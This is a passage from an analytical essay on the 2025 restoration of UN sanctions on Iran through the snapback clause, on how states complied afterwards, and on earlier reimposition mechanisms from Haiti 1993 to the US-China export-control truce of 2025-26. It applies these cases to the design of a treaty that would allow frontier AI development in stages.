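It is less clear whether the E3 had finished the procedure. They had suspended it, and stages designed to take 35 days had stretched over more than five years. Paragraph 36 does not specify whether the procedure counts as exhausted when a complaint has been left dormant. The E3 could have reduced the doubt by lodging a new complaint in early July 2025. The full 35 days would still have ended before 28 August, though Russia and Iran might have disputed that complaint too.

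The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, answered that none of this was necessary. She told the Council on 19 September that the snapback required only for a participant state to give notice of what it believed was significant non-performance (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). That is a correct reading of the resolution. Paragraph 37 of the JCPOA requires more, but even there a complainant has only to describe its efforts to exhaust the procedure, not to prove that every stage is complete.

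The E3 did not rely on Woodward's reading alone, and devoted a whole section of their notification to their good-faith efforts. In their *Letter dated 20 November 2025*, they said they had followed the steps in Resolution 2231 "to the letter", but they made no such claim about the steps in the JCPOA.

The E3 thus had a good legal case, weakened by a gap in the dispute procedure. It prevailed partly because few members wanted to exploit that gap. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, raised a point of order against holding the vote on 19 September, lost, and then voted for the draft. If thirteen members had shared his view and the president had agreed with them, they might have used the gap as effectively as the objectors of 2020 used the word "participant". The clause removed the need to win a vote, but it still depended on others recognising the notification as valid.

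### Who may complain after a party leaves

A treaty that opened AI development in stages would need to settle whether a member that has left can still call for a return to exclusivity. Craft's reading, under which it can, would be dangerous. A country could quit the agreement to train its own large models, then use its right to complain to shut every licensed developer in the remaining member states out of frontier work while its own laboratories carried on.

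The simplest rule would give the right only to states that are members on the day they complain, and would end membership on a fixed date after written notice. The JCPOA had no such rule, and Craft's argument depended on its absence. She observed that the United States had never notified the Council that it was reimposing its sanctions and that Resolution 2231 did not require it to. Drafters would also have to say what happens to a pending complaint when the state that made it leaves. If the complaint lapsed, an offender could escape by persuading that state to leave.

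If members lose a right when they leave an agreement, enough of them must hold it for the right to survive a few departures. The Iran clause narrowly met this condition. After the United States left, only France and the United Kingdom had both the right to notify the Council and a veto they might use against Iran.

A member should not lose the right to trigger snapback over an alleged breach, since a member accused of cheating could always accuse its accuser. A prior ruling by an agreed body could remove the right, but that would give the body a say in whether the clause works.

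### How far the expiry date set the timing

The E3 waited through six years of Iranian breaches, and by their count more than 60 IAEA reports of them, before using the snapback. They acted less than three weeks before the last date on which a notification could take effect, because the clause would expire on 18 October 2025. Their letters strongly suggest that the approaching expiry prompted the move. In August they wrote that without a new agreement they "cannot let the relevant decisions" of the Council lapse, and the notification mentions acting "before the termination" of the resolution's provisions. Davenport, in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (2025), also presents the move as following failed talks on extending the mechanism.

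The events of June 2025 might have provoked a snapback even without the deadline, since Iran had shut out the inspectors and nobody outside the country could say where its most enriched uranium was. But those events alone don't easily explain the July offer, in which the E3 were willing to wait if they could keep the power to act later. With no expiry date, they would have had that power anyway. So although Iran's conduct gave them grounds for a snapback, the deadline was probably why they acted that summer.

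The expiry date alone would have let the E3 wait until about 17 September. They seem to have acted earlier because Russia was to take over the Council presidency in October. Security Council Report explains the end-of-August deadline as a way to finish before then, and a notification had to come by 31 August for its thirty days to run out in September. Formally, a hostile president could not have stopped the sanctions by delaying a vote. After 2020, though, the E3 had reason to fear a president who denied that there was anything to vote on.

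The American attempt fits the same pattern of a government running out of time to preserve a restriction or a power. Washington tried to extend the arms embargo two months before it lapsed, failed, and turned to the snapback within a week. The Iran clause made the time pressure worse because it was much easier to use than to extend. France could bring the sanctions back on its own, but an extension needed nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

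The same imbalance in an AI agreement could lead members to close the field over a breach they had tolerated for years, simply because their power to close it was about to expire. Drafters could reduce this pressure by keeping the clause in force as long as the main limits it protects. For Iran's caps on enrichment and stockpiles, that would have meant until early 2031. Drafters could also let a single member extend the clause once, for say six months, without a vote. Either change would make states that expect to be the clause's target less willing to accept it, as Iran's insistence on the ten-year limit suggests.

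## Did states obey the restored sanctions on Iran?

Some states obeyed the restored sanctions, mostly those that had wanted them back. The EU, Britain and Japan restored them within days. Russia and China called the sanctions' return void and kept the Security Council from reviving the bodies that would have monitored other states' compliance. Most other governments said little. The sanctions' effect on Iran is much harder to judge than the conduct of other states. Iran still keeps inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, but it had suspended cooperation before the sanctions returned, and a second war began five months after their return.

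### Who put the sanctions back

Governments have to write UN sanctions into their own law before customs officers can seize goods or banks can freeze accounts. The EU's member states did this on 29 September 2025, the first working day after the sanctions returned. They also restored measures the UN had never required, including a ban on importing Iranian oil and gas and a freeze on the Iranian central bank's assets. Britain put people and companies linked to the nuclear programme back on its sanctions list the same day, and Japan renewed its asset freezes.

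These governments might have acted without the clause, since nothing stopped the EU from sanctioning Iran on its own. Turkey is better evidence that the clause changed what states did. It trades heavily with Iran, took no part in the snapback and had voted in 2010 against the last of the six resolutions. Yet on 1 October 2025 it froze the assets of the listed Iranians and companies by presidential decree, most likely because it regarded the UN measures as binding again.

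Support for the sanctions held up over the following year. In June 2026, France, Britain, the United States, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates jointly called on all UN members to implement them fully, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). The Emirates' support matters most because so much of Iran's trade passes through Dubai, although signing a statement is much easier than enforcing sanctions in a port. In November the G7 countries repeated their commitment to carry out the restored measures, according to Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, had no obvious reason to exaggerate Western unity.

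Security Council votes give a rough idea of opinion beyond the West. In March 2026 Russia and China objected to holding a meeting on Iran, and the other members overruled them by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Liberia's delegate said that his vote reflected fidelity to the UN Charter and the Council's decisions, not political alignment. The count was the same in June, and again in October according to Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026). In September 2025 Pakistan had voted to keep the sanctions lifted and Somalia had voted against doing so. No other member of the 2026 Council has voted with Russia and China on this, but agreeing to hold a meeting does not commit a government to enforcing the sanctions.

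Most of the UN's 193 members were not on the Council and did not join these statements, and their silence is hard to interpret. Some may have had nothing to enforce because they had almost no trade with Iran, while others may have quietly kept buying Iranian drones. Resolution 1737, the first of the old sanctions resolutions, requires states to report the steps they have taken to a sanctions committee. Those reports would help distinguish these cases, but the committee has not been working.

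Russia and China have refused most clearly. They hold that the E3 had no right to use the clause and that all the UN measures ended permanently with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. In March 2026 they jointly declared that the Council "cannot proceed to re-establish" the committee or its panel of experts, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. Russia told the Council in September that it had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

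### The prohibitions returned without their machinery

The reverse veto restored the prohibitions, and the UN's sanctions website lists them as active, as the American ambassador Mike Waltz pointed out in JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. It also formally restored the committee of all fifteen Council members that Resolution 1737 had created to oversee the sanctions, and the panel of up to eight experts that Resolution 1929 had added. But the clause did not supply the chair that the committee needed to do any work, or the members that the panel needed.

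The Council chooses its committee chairs by consensus. By mid-September 2026 its members had still not agreed on that year's chairs, so the Iran committee had no head and could do nothing, according to the Emirati newspaper The National. The UN Secretariat had proposed eight experts for the panel in April, but diplomats told the newspaper that Russia and China rejected all eight. These appointments also require consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*), so one objecting member was enough to leave the panel empty.

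The panel's mandate then ran out. The snapback had restored Resolution 1929, which created the panel for an initial term of one year, but not the 2015 resolution that last renewed it. Supporters of the sanctions treated that year as starting again in September 2025, which gave the panel until 26 September 2026. On 17 September, when the panel had gone almost a year without any members, the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft.

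The committee and the panel were supposed to return together, but the outcomes differed because the committee's mandate has no fixed term. Russia and China can keep the committee idle, but they can't abolish it without a new resolution, which the Western members could veto.

| Part of the old system | What it needed after September 2025 | What happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions on arms, missile technology and enrichment, and asset freezes | Nothing | The UN lists them as in force; Russia and China call them void |
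| Sanctions committee | A chair, chosen by consensus | It had no chair as late as September 2026 |
| Panel of experts | Members, appointed by consensus | Russia and China rejected all eight candidates |
| Extension of the panel's mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Russia and China vetoed it |
| Council meetings on Iran | Nine votes, with no veto allowed | The Council met in March, June and October 2026 |

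The Council's meetings went ahead because the vote to hold one is procedural and cannot be vetoed. Everything else that needed a new decision failed. The drafters of 2015 had made sure that a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning, but the appointments and renewals that made the sanctions work still needed ordinary Council approval, which could be vetoed. An AI clause could easily repeat this gap.

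Security Council Report (2025) had noted in September 2025 that Russia and China might challenge the committee and the panel even if the sanctions stayed legally binding. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback's success by whether Western governments could recreate the panel. The snapback failed that test, but the test is strict, since European customs officers can enforce an embargo without a UN panel.

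The missing committee causes trouble even for governments that want to comply. Some exceptions to the old asset freezes go through it, so a bank with a legitimate reason to release frozen money may have nobody at the UN to ask. The committee also decides by consensus which names to add to the UN's list of targets, and most entries on that list are now more than a decade old. If an Iranian arms company closes and reopens under a new name, the UN freeze doesn't cover it until someone adds the new name. Until then, the US, UK or EU has to freeze its assets under its own law.

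The dispute has also disrupted the Council's work on matters other than Iran. Pakistan's delegate told the Council in March that the split over the Iran committee was preventing agreement on chairs for the Council's other subsidiary bodies, and proposed settling those appointments separately. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia said that it and China had blocked the Council's whole programme of work for that month rather than accept a briefing from the committee. The two countries also blocked the report that the committee must make to the Council every 90 days under Resolution 1737.

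### Monitoring from outside the UN

After the September veto, France's ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, said his country would study how to ensure that states enforced the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team that includes France, Germany, Britain and the United States, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that Waltz said on 1 October that the United States was "advancing an independent, multilateral panel" to report on compliance worldwide. The United States would form the panel and invite others to join, but Waltz did not explain how it would work.

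Sanctions on North Korea provide the model for monitoring outside the UN. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended the UN panel that had monitored those sanctions for fourteen years. That October the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, described North Korean arms shipments to Russia. Russia would have had a say over what a UN panel could do with that subject, but no member of the new team had any interest in suppressing it.

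An outside team can therefore be quicker and blunter than a UN panel, and no veto can shut it down, but its findings are easier to dismiss. All eleven members of the team monitoring sanctions on North Korea are American allies. The old UN panels included Russian and Chinese experts, and their governments found it awkward to deny findings those experts had agreed to. A UN panel could also use the Security Council's authority to ask any government in writing about a suspicious cargo. An outside team can ask too, but a government that doubts the sanctions exist has little reason to reply.

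This last problem would be worse with the sanctions on Iran than with those on North Korea. Russia ended the monitoring of North Korea, but it had voted for the sanctions resolutions, and they are still in force. It denies that the sanctions on Iran are in force, so even if a report proved a Russian arms sale to Iran, Russia would consider the sale legal.

### Arms, oil and the rial

The evidence on arms suggests that states openly disregarded the embargo, but almost all of it comes from one side. Waltz said in October 2026 that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, and that Iran had exported arms to Russia, to Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro and to African countries. Another American envoy accused Russia of delivering attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026 and of repeatedly acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran, according to VOA, the American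 government's broadcaster. Britain has accused Russia of receiving Iranian-designed drones.

If the dates of the aircraft and helicopter deliveries are right, Russia, a permanent member of the Council, broke the embargo within about four months of its return. The claims are plausible, since Russia says openly that it recognises no embargo and was using Iranian drones in Ukraine years before the snapback. But the United States made the claims while seeking support for the panel responsible for checking them. Russia and China had kept that panel empty, and no independent body has checked the claims.

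Measuring the embargo's effect would require knowing which sales did not happen because a seller feared breaking UN law. Sellers rarely announce these, and even a confirmed list of deliveries would not include them. The embargo probably deterred some countries that had no stake in the dispute, but it was never likely to deter Iran's main arms partner.

Oil sales are a poor test of whether states obeyed the UN sanctions, because the sanctions never banned buying Iranian oil. The EU does ban it, but European refiners had bought almost none since the United States reimposed its own sanctions in 2018. China takes most of Iran's exports and rejects both sets of restrictions. Estimates from tanker-tracking companies showed no clear drop in Iran's oil exports in the autumn of 2025, which is roughly what one would expect and doesn't show that states ignored the UN sanctions.

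The American sanctions reach much further than the UN's. They threaten foreign banks and companies with exclusion from the American financial system if they deal with Iran, even where their own governments allow it. They had already been in force for seven years at the time of the snapback, and Washington kept adding to them. On the day of the panel veto in September 2026, the Treasury and State Departments targeted two companies, BitBank and Pishtaz Simorgh, accusing them of using digital currency to give sanctioned Iranians access to international finance. A Korean bank that refuses an Iranian payment today would very likely have refused it in August 2025.

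The Iranian rial did weaken, from about 1.1 million to the dollar on the open market when the sanctions returned, a record low at the time, to about 1.4 million by the end of December 2025. The snapback probably contributed, if only by making Iranians more pessimistic about a deal with the West. But traders had known since 28 August that the sanctions were likely to return, so part of the effect should have come earlier. Inflation, American pressure and the fear of another war were also pushing the rial down. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to the snapback's effect.

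Trade figures for 2026 are even less useful. War broke out on 28 February, and by November the G7 was calling for free navigation in the Strait of Hormuz and backing a French and British plan for a coalition to open it. Most of Iran's seaborne trade passes through or near that strait, so trade could have fallen during the war even without UN sanctions.

### Iran and the inspectors

Iran had begun to shut out the inspectors before the E3 acted. The IAEA stopped its work when the strikes of June 2025 began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. These dates appear in the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

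The threat of the snapback may briefly have made Iran more willing to accept inspections. The Cairo agreement, which Araghchi and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed twelve days after the E3's notification, set out procedures for inspections at all of Iran's declared nuclear sites, including the bombed ones. Iran had an obvious reason to sign during the thirty days, when a concession could still have persuaded the E3 to stop the snapback.

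That reason disappeared once the sanctions returned. Araghchi said in early October that the agreement could no longer serve as a basis for cooperation. Iran formally ended it in a letter of 20 November 2025, the day the IAEA's board adopted a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. It was probably the resolution that prompted the letter, and the snapback that had already left little of the agreement to end.

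The E3 could defend restoring sanctions despite the inspection deal by saying that Iran had carried out very little of it and that their power to act was about to expire. The threat of snapback gave Iran a reason to make concessions for thirty days, but once the E3 carried it out, they had nothing further to threaten at the UN. They also had little to offer, because they could not lift the restored sanctions by themselves.

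Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It has not been able to verify any of it since. Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that the agency still could not confirm that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. His statement does not mean that Iran has moved the uranium or begun to make a bomb, and he added that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing the bombed sites. However, satellite images cannot show how many containers are stored in a tunnel.

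Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, the one exception to the general lack of access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never entered, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported. Iran declared the plant shortly before the strikes of June 2025 and agreed to an inspection, but the attacks prevented it, and Iran has refused every request since.

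In June 2026 the IAEA's board demanded urgent access from Iran but did not involve the Security Council, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council, the first such referral in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

The IAEA's previous report of Iran to the Security Council, in 2006, led to the sanctions that the snapback has now restored. This time further Council action is unlikely because Russia and China oppose it, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Restoring the old sanctions gave the Council no new way to respond to what Iran has done since.

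Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, responded to the referral by saying the strikes had made safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible." Two weeks later, President Masoud Pezeshkian took a softer line, saying Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November, Russia, speaking also for China and Iran, told the IAEA's board that inspections could fully resume only after hostilities had ended and Iran had convincing guarantees against new attacks, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*.

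In 2025, Iranian officials warned that the return of sanctions could lead Iran to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis of its obligation to accept inspections. As of mid-November 2026, Iran had not carried out this threat, its most serious, but it was refusing most of what the treaty requires.

### What the wars make impossible to know

The restored resolutions demand that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran may well have stopped, although the IAEA can't confirm it. If it has, the most likely reason is that Israel and the United States had destroyed or badly damaged its enrichment plants three months before the demand returned. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors could be a protest against the sanctions, or it could be meant to keep countries that might bomb its uranium from learning where it is. In its statements in the autumn of 2026, Iran stressed the attacks more than the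 sanctions, but it would probably have done so whatever its real reason, because being bombed is a more sympathetic excuse.

The snapback's own effect is easiest to observe from 28 September 2025 to 28 February 2026, after the sanctions had returned and before the new war. In those five months Iran ended the Cairo agreement, the rial fell sharply and, if the American claims are right, Russia delivered military equipment. None of this looks like success for the sanctions, but five months is a short time for an embargo to work. The strikes of June 2025 and the American sanctions were also still affecting Iran's behaviour, and Iran might have kept the inspectors out even if the E3 had let the clause expire.

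Since then it has become even harder to separate the causes. Gulf states that might have stayed neutral may have backed the sanctions because Iran was attacking its neighbours. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reported that in late October 2026 President Trump was still wondering aloud whether to make a deal with Iran or "finish them off". If the Iranian government expects more bombing, a UN arms embargo will not be the main factor in its decision about inspectors.

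The other powers' conduct is much easier to separate from the effects of the wars. The EU restored its sanctions two days after the deadline, and Russia announced the day before the deadline that it would not recognise the restored sanctions. Both acted five months before the war of 2026. Each government did roughly what its vote in the Council that September suggested it would. Turkey, which had no vote, is the most interesting exception. The sanctions would be easier to assess if a working committee had collected evidence on the many other countries without a vote.

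## How have other provisions for reimposing restrictions performed?

Governments have often tried to arrange in advance for restrictions to return. Five other cases, from 1993 to 2026, involve UN sanctions, EU budget penalties, American oil sanctions and trade controls. The rules for reimposing restrictions ranged from a loose promise to a fixed date, but in every case somebody could still decide whether they returned.

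### Haiti, 1993

In September 1991, soldiers led by Lieutenant-General Raoul Cédras overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. A UN oil and arms embargo and a freeze on funds took effect on 23 June 1993. Ten days later, Cédras and Aristide signed the Governors Island Agreement, under which Cédras would retire early, Aristide would return on 30 October, and the sanctions would stop once a new prime minister took office.

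According to the United Nations' history of its Haiti mission, the Security Council agreed in July to provide for the "automatic termination" of that relief if the military broke the agreement. But in *Resolution 861 (1993)*, which suspended the sanctions on 27 August, the Council only "confirms its readiness" to end the suspension if the Secretary-General reported that the parties had not complied in good faith. If he had reported a breach and the Council had not acted, the sanctions would have stayed suspended.

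The Council kept its promise anyway. On 11 October armed civilians in Port-au-Prince stopped a ship from landing 220 members of the UN mission. Two days later the Secretary-General reported that Haiti's commanders had broken their commitments. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand Two Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting* (1993) shows that the members met at 6.40 that evening, adopted Resolution 873 by fifteen votes to none, and finished 25 minutes later. Under the resolution, the sanctions would return just before midnight on 18 October unless the military complied first. It didn't, and the suspension ended after 52 days.

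Any permanent member of the Council could have vetoed this ordinary resolution, but none backed the Haitian generals. Haiti therefore shows that a vague promise can be enough when the powerful states agree. We can't tell from this case whether such a promise would work if one of them were determined to use its veto, which is the problem the Iran clause's reverse veto was meant to solve.

The sanctions returned quickly but achieved little. Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador, told the Council that sanctions had brought the Haitian military to the bargaining table that summer, and she hoped their renewal would be another "wake-up call". The next day, assassins killed Aristide's justice minister. According to the summary of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 875 (1993)*, the Council called on states on 16 October to halt ships bound for Haiti. Cédras was still in command when the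 date for Aristide's return passed.

By the following spring, the Secretary-General had concluded that the restored sanctions had been ineffective. The Council imposed much broader sanctions in May 1994 and authorised the use of force in July. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Haiti*, the generals agreed to leave only in September, when they learned that an American intervention was under way. Aristide returned on 15 October, protected by about 20,000 American troops.

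Sanctions may have persuaded Cédras to sign an agreement and then failed to make him carry it out because giving up power by October was a much larger demand than promising in July to do so later.

### Yugoslavia, 1995

Two years later, the UN Security Council wrote a much stronger clause into Resolution 1022 (1995). During the war in Bosnia, the Council had imposed sanctions on the Bosnian Serbs and on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. On 22 November 1995, the day after the parties initialled the Dayton peace agreement, the resolution suspended the sanctions on Yugoslavia. The sanctions on the Bosnian Serbs would be suspended once their forces had withdrawn behind agreed lines.

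The High Representative, the civilian who oversaw the peace agreement, and the commander of the international military force could each bring the sanctions back. If either reported that Yugoslavia or the Bosnian Serb authorities were "failing significantly to meet their obligations", the suspension would end on the fifth day after the Council received the report, unless the Council decided otherwise.

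If the High Representative's report had reached the Council on 1 July, the sanctions would have returned on 6 July unless the Council passed a new resolution, which the United States could have vetoed. The Council had therefore adopted a reverse veto twenty years before the Iran deal, and Russia did not block it.

The resolution's one weakness on paper was that the commander could act only on a report "transmitted through the appropriate political authorities", which gave the governments behind the force a chance to stop the report. The High Representative faced no such condition, though he could act only on matters within his mandate.

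Neither official ever used the power, despite serious grounds for doing so. The international war crimes tribunal in The Hague wanted Yugoslavia and the Bosnian Serbs to hand over suspects, including the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, and his general, Ratko Mladić. In June 1996, 49 of the accused were still at large. Shortly before the Atlanta Olympics, the tribunal's president, Antonio Cassese, proposed selective economic sanctions and a sports boycott, according to the ICTY's *The President of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia* (1996). But Cassese could not trigger the clause himself and could only complain to the Council.

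Carl Bildt, the High Representative, preferred to threaten sanctions. On 12 June he warned the top Bosnian Serb officials that sanctions would return if they kept ignoring the Dayton agreement. The presidents of Serbia, Montenegro and Yugoslavia then publicly accused those officials of hiding the warning from their own parliament and government, in a statement quoted by the Serbian Digest. The governments overseeing the peace supported Bildt through the Peace Implementation Council, whose *PIC Florence Conclusions* (1996) declared that sanctions would return under Resolution 1022 if circumstances made this necessary. The Council left the monitoring to Bildt and the commander. A week later, his spokesman said Bildt had not given up the option of sanctions, according to Hina's *Bildt Could Encourage Serbs to Extradite Karadzic with Sanctions*.

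The threat probably had some effect. On 18 July the American envoy Richard Holbrooke brokered a deal under which Karadžić gave up the Bosnian Serb presidency and promised to leave politics, according to the High Representative's office (OHR, 1996). In a report sent to the Council in *Letter dated 9 July 1996 from the Secretary-General* (Boutros-Ghali and Bildt, 1996), Bildt credited "intensive pressure", including possible sanctions, with the release of most registered prisoners from the war. He also wrote that the prospect of losing economic aid had improved compliance several times in three months. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the sanctions clause.

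But the suspects stayed free. Bosnia's UN ambassador, Muhamed Sacirbey, called for sanctions in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 18 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative* (1996) and asked the Council's members not to confuse removing men from office with arresting them. Four days later he told reporters that Karadžić's removal was a positive step but did not meet the demand for arrests, according to the United Nations (1996). The Council ended both the sanctions and the clause on 1 October 1996, after elections in Bosnia. Karadžić remained at large until 2008. IWPR, an organisation that reports on war crimes trials, found that none of the tribunal's later complaints to the Council had led it to force Yugoslavia to comply.

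Bildt had understandable reasons to hold back. The elections were only weeks away, and a report about the Bosnian Serbs would also have ended the suspension for Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia's most powerful politician, the Serbian president Slobodan Milošević, was one of the few people who could put pressure on the Bosnian Serbs. The clause gave Bildt one very large sanction, and he might have lost the help he needed by using it.

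### The EU's budget rules, 2011 to 2016

The EU's budget rules concern penalties, not the return of lifted restrictions, but they now use the same kind of reversed vote, in which a measure takes effect unless members vote to stop it. Member states are supposed to keep their budget deficits within 3 per cent of GDP. In 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted to move France and Germany closer to penalties for exceeding the limit. It needed a qualified majority of finance ministers and did not get one, so large countries could evidently protect themselves and each other.

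In 2011, during the debt crisis, the EU changed its rules for fining countries that use the euro, so that ministers must vote to block a fine rather than to approve one. Under Regulation 1173/2011, ministers first decide, on the Commission's recommendation, that a country has failed to take effective action against its deficit. The Commission then has twenty days to recommend a fine, normally 0.2 per cent of GDP. The fine stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects or changes it within ten days.

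A qualified majority means at least 55 per cent of the voting countries, representing at least 65 per cent of their combined population. Nineteen countries used the euro in 2016, and the accused country could not vote. To block a fine on Spain, at least ten of the other eighteen would have had to vote against it, including enough large countries to meet the population test. Abstentions would not have counted towards that majority.

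The first real test of the rule came that year. Spain's deficit for 2015 was about 5.1 per cent of GDP, against a target of 4.2 per cent. Portugal's was about 4.4 per cent, when it was supposed to be below 3 per cent. On 12 July 2016 the finance ministers decided that neither country had taken effective action. Spain faced a fine of about €2 billion, and Portugal faced a fine of somewhat less than €400 million.

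Neither Spain nor Portugal paid a fine. The regulation also allowed the Commission to recommend a smaller fine, or none, because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country concerned. Both countries sent requests. On 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero, citing the difficult economic conditions, both countries' reforms and their promises to comply.

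The reversed vote then worked as written, and the Commission's recommendation took effect in early August because no qualified majority opposed it. If Germany and the Netherlands had wanted a fine, they would have needed that majority to impose it. The drafters had meant to stop finance ministers from sparing each other penalties. The rule did that, but it also made the Commission's own leniency hard to overturn.

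The Commission had also controlled the timing. In May 2016 it put off its assessment of both countries until July, after Spain's general election. A separate rule also required it to propose suspending some of their EU funding. It discussed a suspension with the European Parliament for months, then dropped the idea in November after finding that the two countries were now doing enough.

The Commission may have been right about the economics. Portugal's deficit fell below 3 per cent in 2016 and Spain's did in 2018, and a large fine would have added to both deficits. But supporters had described the rule as nearly automatic, and its use had come to depend on whether punishment seemed wise. A year earlier, the Commission had asked for a fine against Spain because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending, and ministers had imposed one of nearly €19 million by an ordinary vote.

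### Venezuela, 2023 to 2024

The United States used a simpler device with Venezuela. On 17 October 2023 President Nicolás Maduro's government and the opposition signed an agreement in Barbados on conditions for a presidential election in 2024. The next day the US Treasury issued General License 44, which allowed most transactions with Venezuela's oil and gas sector for six months. The sanctions stayed in force and the licence was a temporary exception to them, so they would apply again on 18 April 2024 unless the Treasury renewed the licence.

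Washington announced political conditions in public statements but did not write them into the licence. Venezuela had until the end of November to set out a process for letting barred candidates run and to begin releasing political prisoners and detained Americans. No outside body would judge whether Maduro had done so. The Treasury could amend or revoke the licence at any time, and it could renew it even if he had done nothing.

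Maduro met some of the conditions. He released ten Americans in a prisoner exchange in December and later set an election date. But in January 2024 Venezuela's supreme court upheld a ban on the opposition's chosen candidate, María Corina Machado. Within days the United States revoked a separate licence for trade with the state gold-mining company and warned that it would not renew the oil licence without progress. The warning gave Maduro more than two months' notice, but Machado stayed off the ballot.

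On 17 April, the day before the oil licence was due to expire, the Treasury replaced it with one that gave companies until 31 May to wind up their business. So even a government that had set the deadline itself and wanted the sanctions back did not simply let the licence expire. The general relief ended, but officials kept much of the power to decide who could trade. They kept an existing licence for the American oil company Chevron and offered to consider requests from other companies one at a time, and several received permission to carry on.

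The political result was poor. Maduro's government claimed victory in the July election without publishing detailed results, while the opposition produced tally sheets showing that its candidate had won by a wide margin. Perhaps Maduro would not have risked losing power for any oil licence. If so, the relief failed in Venezuela and Haiti for similar reasons, since each ruler would have had to give up office to keep it.

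The expiry date made it easier for Washington to act, because it had to explain letting relief end rather than imposing new sanctions. Companies also knew from the start that their permission might last only six months. Any renewable licence for AI development would have the same advantage, but the issuer could still renew it after a breach.

### The United States and China, from November 2025

The deadline in the most recent case has no condition attached. At the end of September 2025, the US Commerce Department's "affiliates rule" extended the export licence requirements for listed firms to foreign companies at least half owned by such firms. Stakes are added together, so 30 per cent held by one listed firm and 20 per cent by another are enough (National Law Review, *BIS's 50% Rule*, 2026). In October China greatly widened its controls on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets,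 electronics and weapons.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each government suspended its new controls for a year. China also suspended an earlier ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which have chipmaking and military uses. It kept its separate ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The affiliates rule was due to return on 10 November 2026 and the ban on the metals on 28 November. The controls would return if both governments did nothing, and nobody had to prove a breach.

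The restrictions didn't return. On 23 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two countries would extend their truce by two months. For weeks, exporters had no official confirmation that this covered the affiliates rule, and lawyers advised them to prepare for its return, as the National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) described. The formal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), appeared on 9 November, the last day of the original suspension, and postponed the rule to 10 January 2027.

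China announced a matching extension for rare earths on the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended the suspension of its metals ban until 27 January, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The two governments' deadlines no longer quite match, so if the truce ends in January, the American rule will return more than two weeks before China's metals ban.

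The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided the default with very little effort. It did not need a vote in Congress, China's signature on its notice, or a finding that China had behaved well. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the bureau gave no substantive reason beyond the need to extend the earlier suspension, and that it could also reinstate the rule without further notice. Washington can therefore bring the controls back early if it thinks China has cheated, or keep postponing them whatever China does.

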